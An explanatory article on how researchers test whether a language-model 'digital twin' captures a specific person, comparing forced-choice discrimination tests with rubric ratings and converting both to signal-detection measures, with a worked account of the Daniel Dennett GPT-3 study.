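# Discrimination tests and rubric ratings for judging whether a model captures a person

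## What are the two ways of testing whether a model captures a person?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the role of a particular person if it has enough information about them. Researchers call the result a digital twin, a clone or a replica. People build these models to stand in for survey respondents, draft replies to messages, simulate users when training other AI systems, or let readers question a simulated philosopher. All of these uses depend on the model's answers resembling the person's, and there are two main ways to check whether they do. In a discrimination test, a judge sees the person's real answer alongside the model's and tries to pick out the real one. In a rubric rating, a judge scores one answer at a time for fidelity to the person, using written criteria.

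*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared one volunteer's answers with those of several models of that person, built from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. One question was whether the volunteer felt more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or to the slower life of smaller ones. The volunteer said big cities, because "you get to meet all kinds of people" there. One of the models replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?"

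In a discrimination test, a friend of the volunteer would see both replies in random order and say which is real. For a rubric rating, the friend would see only the reply that begins "Ah, that's a tough one" and might rate it from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the volunteer. A friend comparing the replies can see that one gives an opinion and the other avoids giving one. The evasive reply is friendly and fluent, and it contradicts nothing the volunteer believes because it asserts almost nothing, so a friend rating it alone has to notice that an opinion is missing in order to mark it down.

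The target is the real person the model should capture. A foil is any answer in a test that is not the target's own, whether it comes from the model, another person or a human impersonator. A forced choice is a discrimination test that shows a fixed number of answers, exactly one of which is the target's. A two-choice test has one foil, so its chance rate, the success rate of blind guessing, is 50%. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) describes a five-choice test of a Daniel Dennett model, where four foils lower the chance rate to 20%. A rubric is the set of criteria for a rating, usually with a line on what each mark means.

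The word "real" in the definition of a target matters because much of the literature on "personas" isn't about specific people. *AI YOU Town* (2026) separates models of a demographic group, a fictional character or public figure, and an individual whose preferences change over time. A judge can check a demographic persona against a description, but an individual can always differ from the description.

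### How researchers make a model of a person

The simplest method is prompting. The builder writes a description of the target, or pastes samples of the target's writing, into the prompt, and the model itself does not change.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, applied this method to the paper's lead author, who took a 120-item personality test, described his writing habits, wrote a 2,400-word autobiography in an hour and gathered 434,085 messages from six platforms. Each time somebody sent a new chat message, a search program fetched the 50 stretches of old conversation that most resembled the current one and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A typical prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including about 25,000 from old messages.

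Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on the target's own writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers took excerpts from a literary author's books and obtained a description of what each one contained. They then trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn each description back into the excerpt, with an instruction to emulate the author's style and voice. Because the description supplies the content, the model learns to supply the wording. This suits a study of style, but it gives the model much less practice at deciding what the author would have wanted to say.

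Many builders combine methods. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the volunteer's messages, gave an untuned copy access to the messages through retrieval or a memory system, and tried both together. The "tough one" reply came from fine-tuning alone. With a memory system added, the model expressed the volunteer's view, answering that "small cities are too slow for me". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, start from a person's earlier posts and another model's summary of that person's stable traits. They then train their model further, using a judge's verdicts as the reward.

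A model of a person can be built from survey answers as well as prose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes using long-running survey panels, which hold hundreds of answers per person and record how those answers change over the years. It describes the task of such a model, or twin, as starting from one person's real responses and answering new questions as that person would.

### Four questions that tests run together

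A correct pick or a high mark can rest on any of four judgements, and studies often fail to keep them apart.

People associate the question *Is this a human or a machine?* with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine might try to pass for a human in a written conversation. The judge doesn't need to know anything about a particular person. In the study materials of *PersonaFactory* (2026), for instance, participants read a message and say whether a human wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who had its ideas, since a person can write up a machine's ideas or have a machine polish their own.

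In a discrimination test, a judge decides whether someone is person A or person B. The test doesn't have to involve a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues began with groups of three people who knew one another. One of them, the questioner, chatted by text with the other two for up to ten minutes about a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. One of those two was the target and the other was an impersonator. The set problem and a rule against off-topic personal questions kept the questioner from identifying the target by asking about, say, last year's birthday present. If the questioner guessed correctly, the questioner and the target each earned five dollars. Otherwise, the impersonator earned ten.

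When a model writes the foil, the first two questions merge. A judge can find the target's answer by knowing the target, or by recognizing how chatbots write and choosing the other reply, so a judge can succeed without having learned anything about the target. Wang and colleagues' test allowed both methods. Their human participants read a person's past messages and chose which of two replies that person had written, knowing that a computer had produced the other. Wang and colleagues also asked an AI judge, in a single sentence, to find the real user's response and the one by an AI imitating that user.

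Wellyanto and colleagues offer a partial remedy by varying the model's opponent. In one arrangement, the model impersonated the lead author and competed against the lead author himself. In another, it competed against one of his friends, who was also impersonating him. The second arrangement therefore tests which imitation people find more convincing, and the friend's performance provides a useful standard for judging the model.

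The quality of an answer is easy to confuse with its fidelity to the target, especially when the target writes well. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures the two separately, so a reader can find an excerpt excellent but unlike the author. For most targets, quality and fidelity will sometimes conflict. *Synthetic Personalities* holds that a useful twin must reproduce a person's "characteristic gaps", including lapses of reasoning. For example, a clear paragraph on interest rates is a bad imitation of someone who knows little about them.

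The question that matters for most uses is *Is this what A would say?*, which is different from asking whether A wrote the answer. People do not repeat themselves exactly. *HumanLM* (2026) gives the example of someone who disagrees with a proposal and might equally well write "not a good start" or "bad idea". Only one of those will be in the record, but a model that produces the other has still captured the person. The real answer can also be the surprising one. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, recalls a question on which a model of Dennett gave an answer that was arguably truer to Dennett's published work than his own reply. A judge who chose the model's answer there was wrong about who wrote it but had good reasons for the choice.

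The risk throughout is shallow imitation, where output reproduces a target's manner and best-known phrases but not their views, reasoning or choices on new questions. "Ah, that's a tough one" is a small example. Such output can pass as human, can pass as A rather than B if the judge goes by style, and may even be a good answer. It fails only as an account of what A would say.

New questions are essential to the definition. A model can answer questions on topics the target has written about by quoting the target, and Schwitzgebel notes that a replica with perfect fidelity would be little more than a tool for pulling quotes. Only questions that the target has not answered in the model's source material can test whether the model captures more than the target's phrases.

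Judges may not notice when a model fails to capture a person's values and preferences. Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the human players after their games about the clues they had used. Most groups mentioned word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, but values and preferences rarely came up. The topics may partly explain this, since one such as a baby elephant on a roof gives players little reason to discuss their political views.

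### Choosing or scoring, side by side or alone

The two methods differ in two respects at once. A discrimination test is comparative and ends in a choice, while a rubric rating is absolute (it concerns one answer with no rival beside it) and ends in a score. Nothing ties these features together, so mixed forms exist. For the question about cities, the possibilities look like this:

| | Answers side by side | One answer alone |
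|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of these replies did the volunteer write? | Did the volunteer write this reply, yes or no? |
| Score | From 1 to 7, which of these two replies is more likely to be the volunteer's? | From 1 to 5, how well does this reply fit the volunteer? |

The ordinary rubric rating belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a typical one as a baseline for their own method. An AI model reads a personality profile, the conversation so far and a single response, then rates the response from 1 (clearly inconsistent with the profile) to 5 (clearly consistent), with 3 for borderline cases. They define fidelity as behaviour that fits the persona's psychology and style. They distinguish it from factual accuracy because a response can mention the correct job and home town and still be out of character. Their own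 method divides fidelity into how a response frames the task, how it relates to the other speaker, and its linguistic style, none of which covers the content of a person's opinions. A rubric rating takes those opinions into account only if the rubric mentions them.

Absolute judgements can also be informal. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) interviewed an online model of the philosopher Peter Singer. Häyry, who knows Singer, found the answers close to what Singer would say, except that the model tended to avoid confrontation at crucial points. Singer had the same impression. So a judge can notice that something is missing without another answer to compare, at least when the judge knows the target that well.

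*PersonaFactory* asks for a yes/no verdict on whether a human wrote a single text. Unlike in a forced choice, a judge can say "yes" every time and so accept every real text and every fake. The number of real texts a judge accepts therefore means little without the number of fakes the judge also accepts.

Wang and colleagues combine a side-by-side comparison with a rubric. Their AI judge marks the real reply and the model's on what each responds to, what the writer was trying to do, and how it is written, then scores the pair from 1 to 7. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, judges ranked six replies, one from the volunteer and five from models, by how plausibly each came from the volunteer.

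Some evaluations use both methods on the same models. *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users, reports both 1-to-5 scores for writing style and interaction style and the results of a test of whether a judge can tell simulated conversations from human ones.

### Who does the judging

Human experts are people who already know the target, such as scholars of a philosopher's work or a private person's friends and colleagues. Guo and colleagues recruited seven acquaintances who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and excluded immediate family.

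Lay readers start with no such knowledge and depend on what the researchers show them. Guo and colleagues gave five strangers a short profile. Wang and colleagues used a longer sample. They had 360 paid participants read each target's earlier conversations, and excluded those who did badly on questions about what they had read.

An AI judge is a language model that rates answers or chooses between them. AI judges now do much of this work because they are cheap and do not tire. Whether one resembles an expert or a lay reader depends on the person being modelled. Desai and colleagues find that the latest models can often name the author of a single anonymous text, provided the author has published enough for the writing to have appeared in the training data. Such a model may know a prolific columnist's prose very well but have no knowledge of how an unpublished person writes.

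It is unclear which method better exposes a shallow imitation. In a discrimination test, the judge can see what the imitation lacks by comparing it with a real answer, but may also pick correctly from punctuation alone. A rubric can focus the judge on views, but the judge must then know or work out what the target's views would be. Comparing the methods also requires a common scale, because 70% correct picks can't be compared directly with an average mark of 3.8. Signal detection theory provides such a scale in d' or AUC, which measure how well a judge tells real answers from imitations, separately from how readily the judge says "real" (the criterion).

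## How can choices and ratings be put on the same scale?

Engineers used signal detection theory in developing radar, to distinguish the echo of an aircraft from random electrical noise. Psychologists then used it to study hearing, vision and memory. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) describes how food scientists later adopted it. They already had several kinds of taste test with different chance rates, and they wanted to measure how different two products taste in a way that did not depend on which test they used.

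### Two overlapping bell curves

In the theory, a judge reduces everything noticeable about an answer to one number, the strength of the evidence that the answer is real. For a friend reading a reply about big cities, that number would combine the opinion, word choice and typing habits. The number varies between answers because people don't always sound like themselves and because the judge's attention varies. The values for real answers form a bell curve, and the values for imitations form another that overlaps it but normally sits lower.

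A judge who must say "real" or "not real" needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "real" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Accepting a real answer is a hit, and accepting an imitation is a false alarm. A judge who becomes more lenient gets more hits but also more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves overlap less.

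Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to work out how far apart they are. This takes a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of real answers and 16% of imitations. The criterion must then lie one standard deviation below the centre of the real curve and one standard deviation above the centre of the imitation curve, so the centres are two standard deviations apart. In general:

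d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the centres. It is positive for a strict judge, negative for a lenient one, and 0 for the judge in the example. If that judge became stricter and accepted only 50% of real answers and 2.3% of imitations, c would rise to 1 and d' would still be 2.

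Published criterion values can be hard to compare because some authors measure the criterion from a different starting point. In a worked example in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in another 60, which gives a d' of 1.17. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the lower curve and gets 0.385, which looks strict. Measured from the midpoint, it is −0.20, which is slightly lenient. Comparing d' values can also be difficult because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, so a judge who never accepts an imitation has no finite d'. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count before calculating the rates.

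A strict or lenient criterion can be the right one. Landy derives where an ideal judge would put it, given how common each kind of answer is and how bad each kind of error is. When both errors are equally bad, the ideal criterion is c = ln(imitations per real answer) / d', where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d' of 1 and equal numbers of real answers and imitations, the ideal c is 0, and the judge accepts 69% of the real answers and 31% of the imitations. If only one answer in five is real, the ideal c rises to 1.39, and the same judge accepts 19% of the real answers and 3% of the imitations. Landy reports that human observers tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. So what researchers tell judges about the mix of answers can change the acceptance rates a great deal without changing how much the judges know about the target.

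### Converting correct choices into d'

In a forced choice the judge doesn't need a criterion. The sensible strategy is to pick whichever answer has the strongest evidence. With two answers on show, the judge is right whenever the real answer's evidence exceeds the foil's. The difference between the two values is d' on average, and because both values vary, its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1. That gives:

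two-choice accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. With more than one foil, the real answer has to beat all of them. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculated the results for a test with m answers from this integral:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

The term φ(x − d') is the height of the real curve at evidence value x, which represents how often the real answer produces that value. Φ(x) is the chance that one foil falls below x, and raising it to the power m − 1 gives the chance that every foil does. The integral adds up the product over all values of x. A d' of 1 gives 76% correct with two answers and 49% with five.

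| d' | Two choices | Three choices | Five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 49% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 79% |

A friend who picks out the volunteer's own reply 70% of the time has a sensitivity (d') of 0.74 when choosing between two replies and 1.66, more than twice as high, when choosing among five.

Forced choices avoid a bias towards saying "real", but judges may still favour one position. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave people and AI models a short story with two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked which was which. When GPT-4 was the judge, it strongly tended to choose the first answer. The usual correction is to swap the order on half the trials and then calculate d' = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2, where H is the rate of choosing the first answer when it is right and F is the rate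 of choosing the first answer when the second is right.

Landy shows that a judge with two answers to compare has √2 times as much separation to work with as a judge with one, and many authors report this larger number as d' without dividing by √2. Zhao and colleagues, for example, give a d' of 1.36 for people trying to spot GPT-4's answers, which corresponds to roughly 0.96 on the yes/no scale. The conversion is approximate because they calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from eight judgements, and then averaged. A reader who compared 1.36 directly with a d' from a yes/no test would wrongly conclude that the forced choice had made people better at telling the answers apart.

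### Turning marks into a curve

A researcher can turn ratings from 1 to 5 into four yes/no tests by counting only 5s as "real", then 4s and 5s, then 3s and above, then 2s and above. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, as though the judge had repeated the test with a more lenient criterion each time.

Take an invented case, in which one judge rates 100 real answers and 100 imitations for fidelity to the target:

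| Mark | Real answers | Imitations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |

With the cut at 4 or more, the judge accepts 60 of the 100 real answers and 30 of the 100 imitations. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d' is about 0.78 and c is about 0.14. The other cuts give:

| Marks that count as "real" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
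|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 25% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 3 or more | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| 2 or more | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | −1.34 |

With the same judge and the same set of marks, the share of imitations that "pass" ranges from 10% to 85% depending on the pass mark. A paper that reported only a pass rate could make this model look very poor or nearly perfect by moving the pass mark. Sensitivity changes much less, and with only 100 answers of each kind, the gap between 0.61 and 0.78 is well within the margin of error.

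A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut. If a judge can't tell the answers apart, the two rates are equal at every cut, so the curve is a diagonal line with half of the square plot beneath it. The better the judge, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and there are no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the judge's performance over all the cuts.

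### Why the area equals two-choice accuracy

The area under the ROC curve connects ratings to choices because it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen imitation, with ties counting half.

Landy's proof divides the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each possible position of the criterion. A strip's height is the share of real answers whose evidence lies exactly at that criterion. Its width, measured from the curve to the right-hand edge, is the share of imitations whose evidence falls below the criterion. Multiplying height by width gives the chance that the real answer falls at that criterion and the imitation falls below it. Adding up the strips gives the chance that the real answer has the stronger evidence, which is the chance that a judge in a two-choice test would pick it.

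The invented table makes it possible to do the same thing by counting. Pairing every real answer with every imitation gives 10,000 pairs:

| Mark of the real answer | Pairs in which it beats the imitation | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 × 90 = 2,250 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| 4 | 35 × 70 = 2,450 | 35 × 20 = 700 |
| 3 | 25 × 40 = 1,000 | 25 × 30 = 750 |
| 2 | 10 × 15 = 150 | 10 × 25 = 250 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 × 15 = 75 |
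| Total | 5,850 | 2,025 |

The real answer gets the higher rating in 58.5% of pairs and ties in 20.25%, so the AUC is 0.585 plus half of 0.2025, or about 0.69. This means that the judge would pick the real answer about 69% of the time if it saw the same answers in pairs, used the same evidence and chose at random when two seemed equally good.

Breaking ties with a coin toss is an assumption, though. A judge may find one of two answers more convincing but give both a 3 because the scale has no mark between 3 and 4. If the judge compared them directly, the better one might win. Depending on how the ties broke, the same marks could correspond to anything from 58.5% to 79% correct choices. Ties are a particular problem with AI judges, which often give the same score to answers of different quality.

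*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example in which one reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the patients, 51 had a disease. Counting pairs gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911. Coarse scales generally make the pair-counting estimate slightly lower. Hanley and McNeil also show that the AUC is the same quantity that the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test uses, so a researcher who already runs that test on fidelity marks can convert the result to an AUC with one division. They describe the calculation as simulating a two-choice test that was never run, and they cite a memory experiment in which the predicted equality between ratings and choices held.

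### Leniency and reversals

Raw scores can't distinguish a judge who sees no difference from one who sees it but is reluctant to say so. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot study in which four commercial AI models judged whether short German chat messages came from students or from an AI. None of the models labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any version of the prompt, so on a simple count they all failed in the same way. Their confidence ratings, however, were very different. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, which means that the model could tell the messages apart to a useful degree but had an extremely strict criterion for answering "AI". For GPT-5.4-mini, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it tended to rate the AI messages as more human than the human ones.

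This last result is a reversal. Laubrock explains that a bias towards answering "human" can't produce a reversal, because it moves the criterion equally for every text and leaves their order unchanged. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that a negative d' can come from chance in a small sample or from judges who mix up the response buttons. Once a study has ruled those out, the model's answers must seem more human to the judges than the real human answers do. A judge with an AUC of 0.25 separates the two kinds of answer as well as one with 0.75, but labels them the wrong way round.

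Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's d' was −1.11 when they asked it to find the answer a person had written, and 0.79 when they asked it to find the AI's answer. The sign changed because GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks, and its own answers were longer than the human ones. Averaging the two results would have suggested that GPT-4 could hardly tell the answers apart, even though it was responding strongly to their length.

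A common scale can also make an apparent disagreement disappear. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in online groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards they said whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as an option, and rated each teammate's humanness from 1 to 7. They labelled 31.7% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans "AI", which gives a d' of 0.12, not reliably above zero. Yet they rated the humans as more human, by 5.40 to 5.10, a statistically significant difference.

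The test statistic that Yan and colleagues report implies a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the two sets of ratings, which would put the human above the AI in about 55% of random pairs. The identification test gave a d' of 0.12, and the uncertainty around that estimate easily includes 0.18. The two methods found about the same very small difference. Only the difference in ratings was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that ratings picked up something identification missed.

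The same data show why c measures leniency better than beta, the older alternative that Yan and colleagues use. Beta is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the criterion. When the curves nearly coincide, this ratio is close to 1 wherever the criterion lies. Their beta of 1.065 therefore suggests only a slight reluctance to say "AI", but their hit and false-alarm rates give a c of about 0.54, which is a marked reluctance.

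### Averaged ratings

Researchers who compare two sets of ratings often report an effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. In the invented table, the averages are 3.65 and 2.85 and the standard deviation is about 1.15, so the effect size is 0.69. This is close to the d' values in the table, but similar values don't show that the two measures are interchangeable.

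An effect size calculated from averaged ratings can't be compared directly with the accuracy of one judge's choices, because averaging cancels out much of the judges' random error. Suppose 16 judges rate every answer, and each judge's ratings have an effect size of 0.7, which corresponds to ranking 69% of pairs correctly. If all of the spread in the ratings came from random error, averaging would cut the standard deviation to a quarter and raise the effect size to 2.8. The panel would then rank more than 97% of pairs correctly, while each judge still managed only 69%. In a real study the inflation would be smaller, because some of the spread comes from differences among the answers, which averaging over judges doesn't remove. It can still be large enough to make a rubric look far more sensitive than a forced choice, when the difference actually comes from comparing a panel with individuals.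 A fair comparison uses single ratings and single choices, or pools both in the same way.

When some judges are more lenient than others, pooling their ratings lowers the apparent d', even if each judge separates the real answers from the imitations well. For example, if some give mostly 2s and others mostly 4s, pooling widens the spread of ratings for both real answers and imitations. Calculating the AUC for each judge and then averaging the results avoids this.

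### When the curves have different widths

The formula for d' assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not be true for a person and a model. A cautious chatbot's imitations might all seem moderately plausible, while the person's own answers range from unmistakable to baffling.

When the two curves have unequal widths, d' depends on where the judge draws the line. In Stanislaw and Todorov's hypothetical example, one observer gives ratings from 1 to 6. The five possible cuts produce d' values of 1.86, 1.56, 0.96, 0.84 and 1.70, so a researcher with a single yes/no test could have reported almost any of them. With ratings, a researcher can detect the unequal widths by replotting the hit and false-alarm rates as z values. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope equals the width of the lower curve divided by the width of the upper one, so equal widths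 give a slope of 1. The slope is 1.28 in their example and almost exactly 1 along the whole line in the invented table.

A yes/no test yields only one point, which isn't enough to check a slope. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore suggest that researchers interested in sensitivity avoid yes/no tests and use ratings or forced choices. For ratings, the AUC is the safer summary because it can be read as the chance of ranking a pair correctly, whatever the shape of the curves.

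### What happened when food scientists compared the methods

The equality between AUC and two-choice accuracy holds only if the judge uses the same evidence in both tests. Tasting experiments suggest that people often don't. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe one in which experienced tasters ranked six margarines against each other, and also tasted them one at a time and said whether each was a particular margarine, "A". Ranking gave a higher AUC (sensory scientists call it the R-index) than single judgements did, whether the tasters had tried only A in advance or all six products, although trying all six helped.

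The likely reason is that a single judgement depends on a boundary in the judge's mind, called the criterion, which shifts from trial to trial. If the criterion's standard deviation is s times that of the evidence, the apparent sensitivity falls to d'/√(1 + s²). A criterion that varies as much as the evidence would reduce a d' of 1 to 0.71 and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.69. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this loss because they don't depend on a criterion. For rubric ratings, this suggests showing judges several examples of real answers and imitations beforehand, so that they have a firmer idea of what a 3 or a 4 looks like.

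Seeing two answers together may also give judges evidence that a single answer lacks, as with the two replies about big cities. In a side-by-side test, both answers respond to the same question, whereas an AUC computed from pooled ratings includes pairs of answers to different questions, some of which make any answer look plausible. If two-choice accuracy is well above the AUC for the same judges and answers, the gap measures how much these advantages helped.

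The wording of the question also matters. In a triangle test, a standard method in the food industry, the taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and has to find the odd one out. A three-choice test can use the same samples but ask which one is strongest. Guessing gives 33% correct answers in both tests, but at a d' of 1, tasters are correct about 42% of the time in the triangle test and 63% in the three-choice test.

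Suppose two weak samples happen to produce sensations of −1.5 and 0.3, and a strong sample produces 1.0. A taster asked for the strongest sample picks the right one. If asked for the odd one out instead, the taster wrongly picks the sample at −1.5, because 0.3 and 1.0 are closer together. A taster asked for the strongest sample knows which direction matters. Without that knowledge, the taster can mistake a random fluctuation in any direction for a real difference.

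Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who sniffed paper strips carrying different concentrations of a scented chemical. When comparing the weakest concentration with the standard, two groups found the odd strip in a triangle test 54% and 57% of the time. When Frijters asked for the weakest or the strongest strip, they succeeded 91% and 80% of the time. Converting the scores to d' with the right formula for each task removed most of the gap, giving 1.66 and 1.84 for the triangle test and 2.28 and 1.63 for the directed choices. Across all the concentrations, the relation between concentration and d' did not differ significantly between the two methods. The experiment had too few people to detect a modest difference, but it rules out the idea that they were as much worse at the triangle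 test as their raw scores suggest.

A triangle result is easy to underrate if it isn't converted to d'. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, a study of whether hens' feed affects the taste of eggs, only about half the panel identified the odd egg, yet the estimates of d' were 1.41 and 1.52. A directed three-choice test with the same sensitivity would have given about 75% correct. For models of people, the triangle test corresponds to asking "Which of these three answers is by someone else?" and the directed test to asking "Which of these three answers is least like the target?"

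Asking whether the same person wrote two replies raises a related problem. Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain that tasters usually answer "same or different?" by using a cutoff for how large a difference must be to count. The cutoff varies between people and over time, much as a criterion does. In one experiment, four judges compared faint salt solutions with water more than 2,000 times, and none switched from this method to classifying each sample on its own. The ordinary formula d' = z(H) − z(F) is wrong for such judgements, which need a formula based on the size of the difference.

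### Independent trials and independent foils

All these calculations treat each judgement as independent evidence. Fifty judgements by one friend about one volunteer provide less evidence than fifty spread over many friends and volunteers, because the same friend's blind spots and the same volunteer's quirks affect every judgement. The estimate of d' may be accurate for that friend and that volunteer, but its margin of error doesn't apply to anyone else. This affects how large a study has to be.

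Forced choices with several foils also require the foils to be independent of one another. The integral multiplies the foils' chances together, and R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the manual page for a program that does this calculation, states the assumption. It is doubtful when one model has written all the foils, because its answers to the same question may share an opening, a structure and an opinion, so that they all seem convincing or unconvincing together. If four foils were effectively copies of one another, the judge would be choosing between only two different answers, and a judge with a d' of 1 would be right 76% of the time instead of 49%. Looking up 76% in the five-choice table would then give a d' of 1.89. The judge may also be able to choose correctly without knowing the target, since the one answer that doesn't resemble the other four is probably the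 real one.

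## Could experts tell Daniel Dennett from a model trained on his books?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, free will, religion and the minds of animals and machines. In 2022, with his permission, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on his writings and tested whether readers could tell its answers from his. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they asked readers to pick out Dennett's answer to each question and to rate every answer, so the same people judged the same answers by both methods. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

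### Fifty answers to ten questions

The team fine-tuned the model on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They then asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as God, free will, animal pain, the self and the work of the philosopher David Chalmers, and he answered each in a short paragraph. The model received the same questions, formatted as an interview in which Dennett was about to reply.

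*Results* (2022), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, describes the mechanical procedure that produced four model answers to each question. If Dennett's answer had 60 words, the team cut the model's text at the first full stop after word 55. They threw out any text that was too short or that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which removed about a third of them, and kept the first four that remained, however good or bad they were. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could choose by punctuation. (One reader looked for telltale dashes anyway, and scored six out of ten.)

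The team did not cherry-pick the model's answers, so the test measures its typical output, including weak answers. The experts' task would have been harder if the team had shown them only the best of many answers. Schwitzgebel agreed with a reader who made this point, but doubted that the experts' success rate would have fallen to chance.

The cutting rule may have made the task easier, because Dennett's answers were complete while the model's stopped at the next convenient full stop. Another reader asked whether a human is more likely to end on a punch line. Dennett did so in both answers that the blog post prints in full, and none of the eight machine answers beside them does. Schwitzgebel also found that he had cut three of the 40 machine answers at the wrong length, including one that became a popular wrong choice, but he judged that dropping those three questions would not have materially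 changed the results.

Some people who heard about the study suspected that the model was merely repeating Dennett's sentences, in which case an expert who chose a machine answer would have been recognizing Dennett's own words. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) gives the team's reply. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found 5% similarity between the machine answers and its comparison texts, and flagged no passage as similar to the training material. A direct search found only five strings of seven or more words in both. The longest contained a book title, and the rest were stock phrases, such as "there is no such thing as a".

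This is good evidence against word-for-word copying. A baseline would make it more informative, since Dennett presumably repeated himself too. A reader asked how much his own ten answers overlapped with his earlier work. The search also can't detect borrowed ideas. Strasser acknowledges that someone could still call the output plagiarism because the model borrows ideas from its training texts without crediting the author.

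### Who took the test, and what they had to do

Dennett or Strasser nominated the 25 experts and contacted them directly. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. Of these, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The last group was 98 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants.

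Experts and blog readers saw all ten questions, each with five answers, with both questions and answers in random order. For each question, they picked the answer they thought Dennett had given, then rated all five from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say").

The lay participants saw only five questions, and their instructions did not name Dennett. The team told them that a well-known philosopher had written one answer to each question and that a computer program trained on that philosopher's works had written the others. They rated how much each answer resembled what a real human philosopher might say, and anyone who identified at least three of the five real answers earned an extra dollar. In effect, they had to recognize a human being who was good at philosophy, rather than a particular person as the experts did.

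### What the picks and the ratings showed

Before running the study, the team predicted that experts would pick correctly at least 80% of the time, but the experts did so 51% of the time. One expert got nine right, none got ten, and most got between three and eight.

| | Experts | Blog readers | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 25 | 302 | 98 |
| Correct picks (chance is 20%) | 51% | 48% | 24% |
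| Equivalent d' | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Equivalent two-choice accuracy | 77% | 75% | 55% |
| Average rating of Dennett's answers | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.11 |
| Average rating of machine answers | 2.34 | 2.65 | 3.08 |

The conversions use the formula for a forced choice with five answers. An expert with a d' of 1.04 would choose correctly about 77% of the time if Dennett's answer appeared beside only one machine answer. The team's prediction of 80% corresponds to a d' of about 2.05, or 93% in a two-choice test. The experts did much worse than expected, but they were further from guessing than "only half right" suggests.

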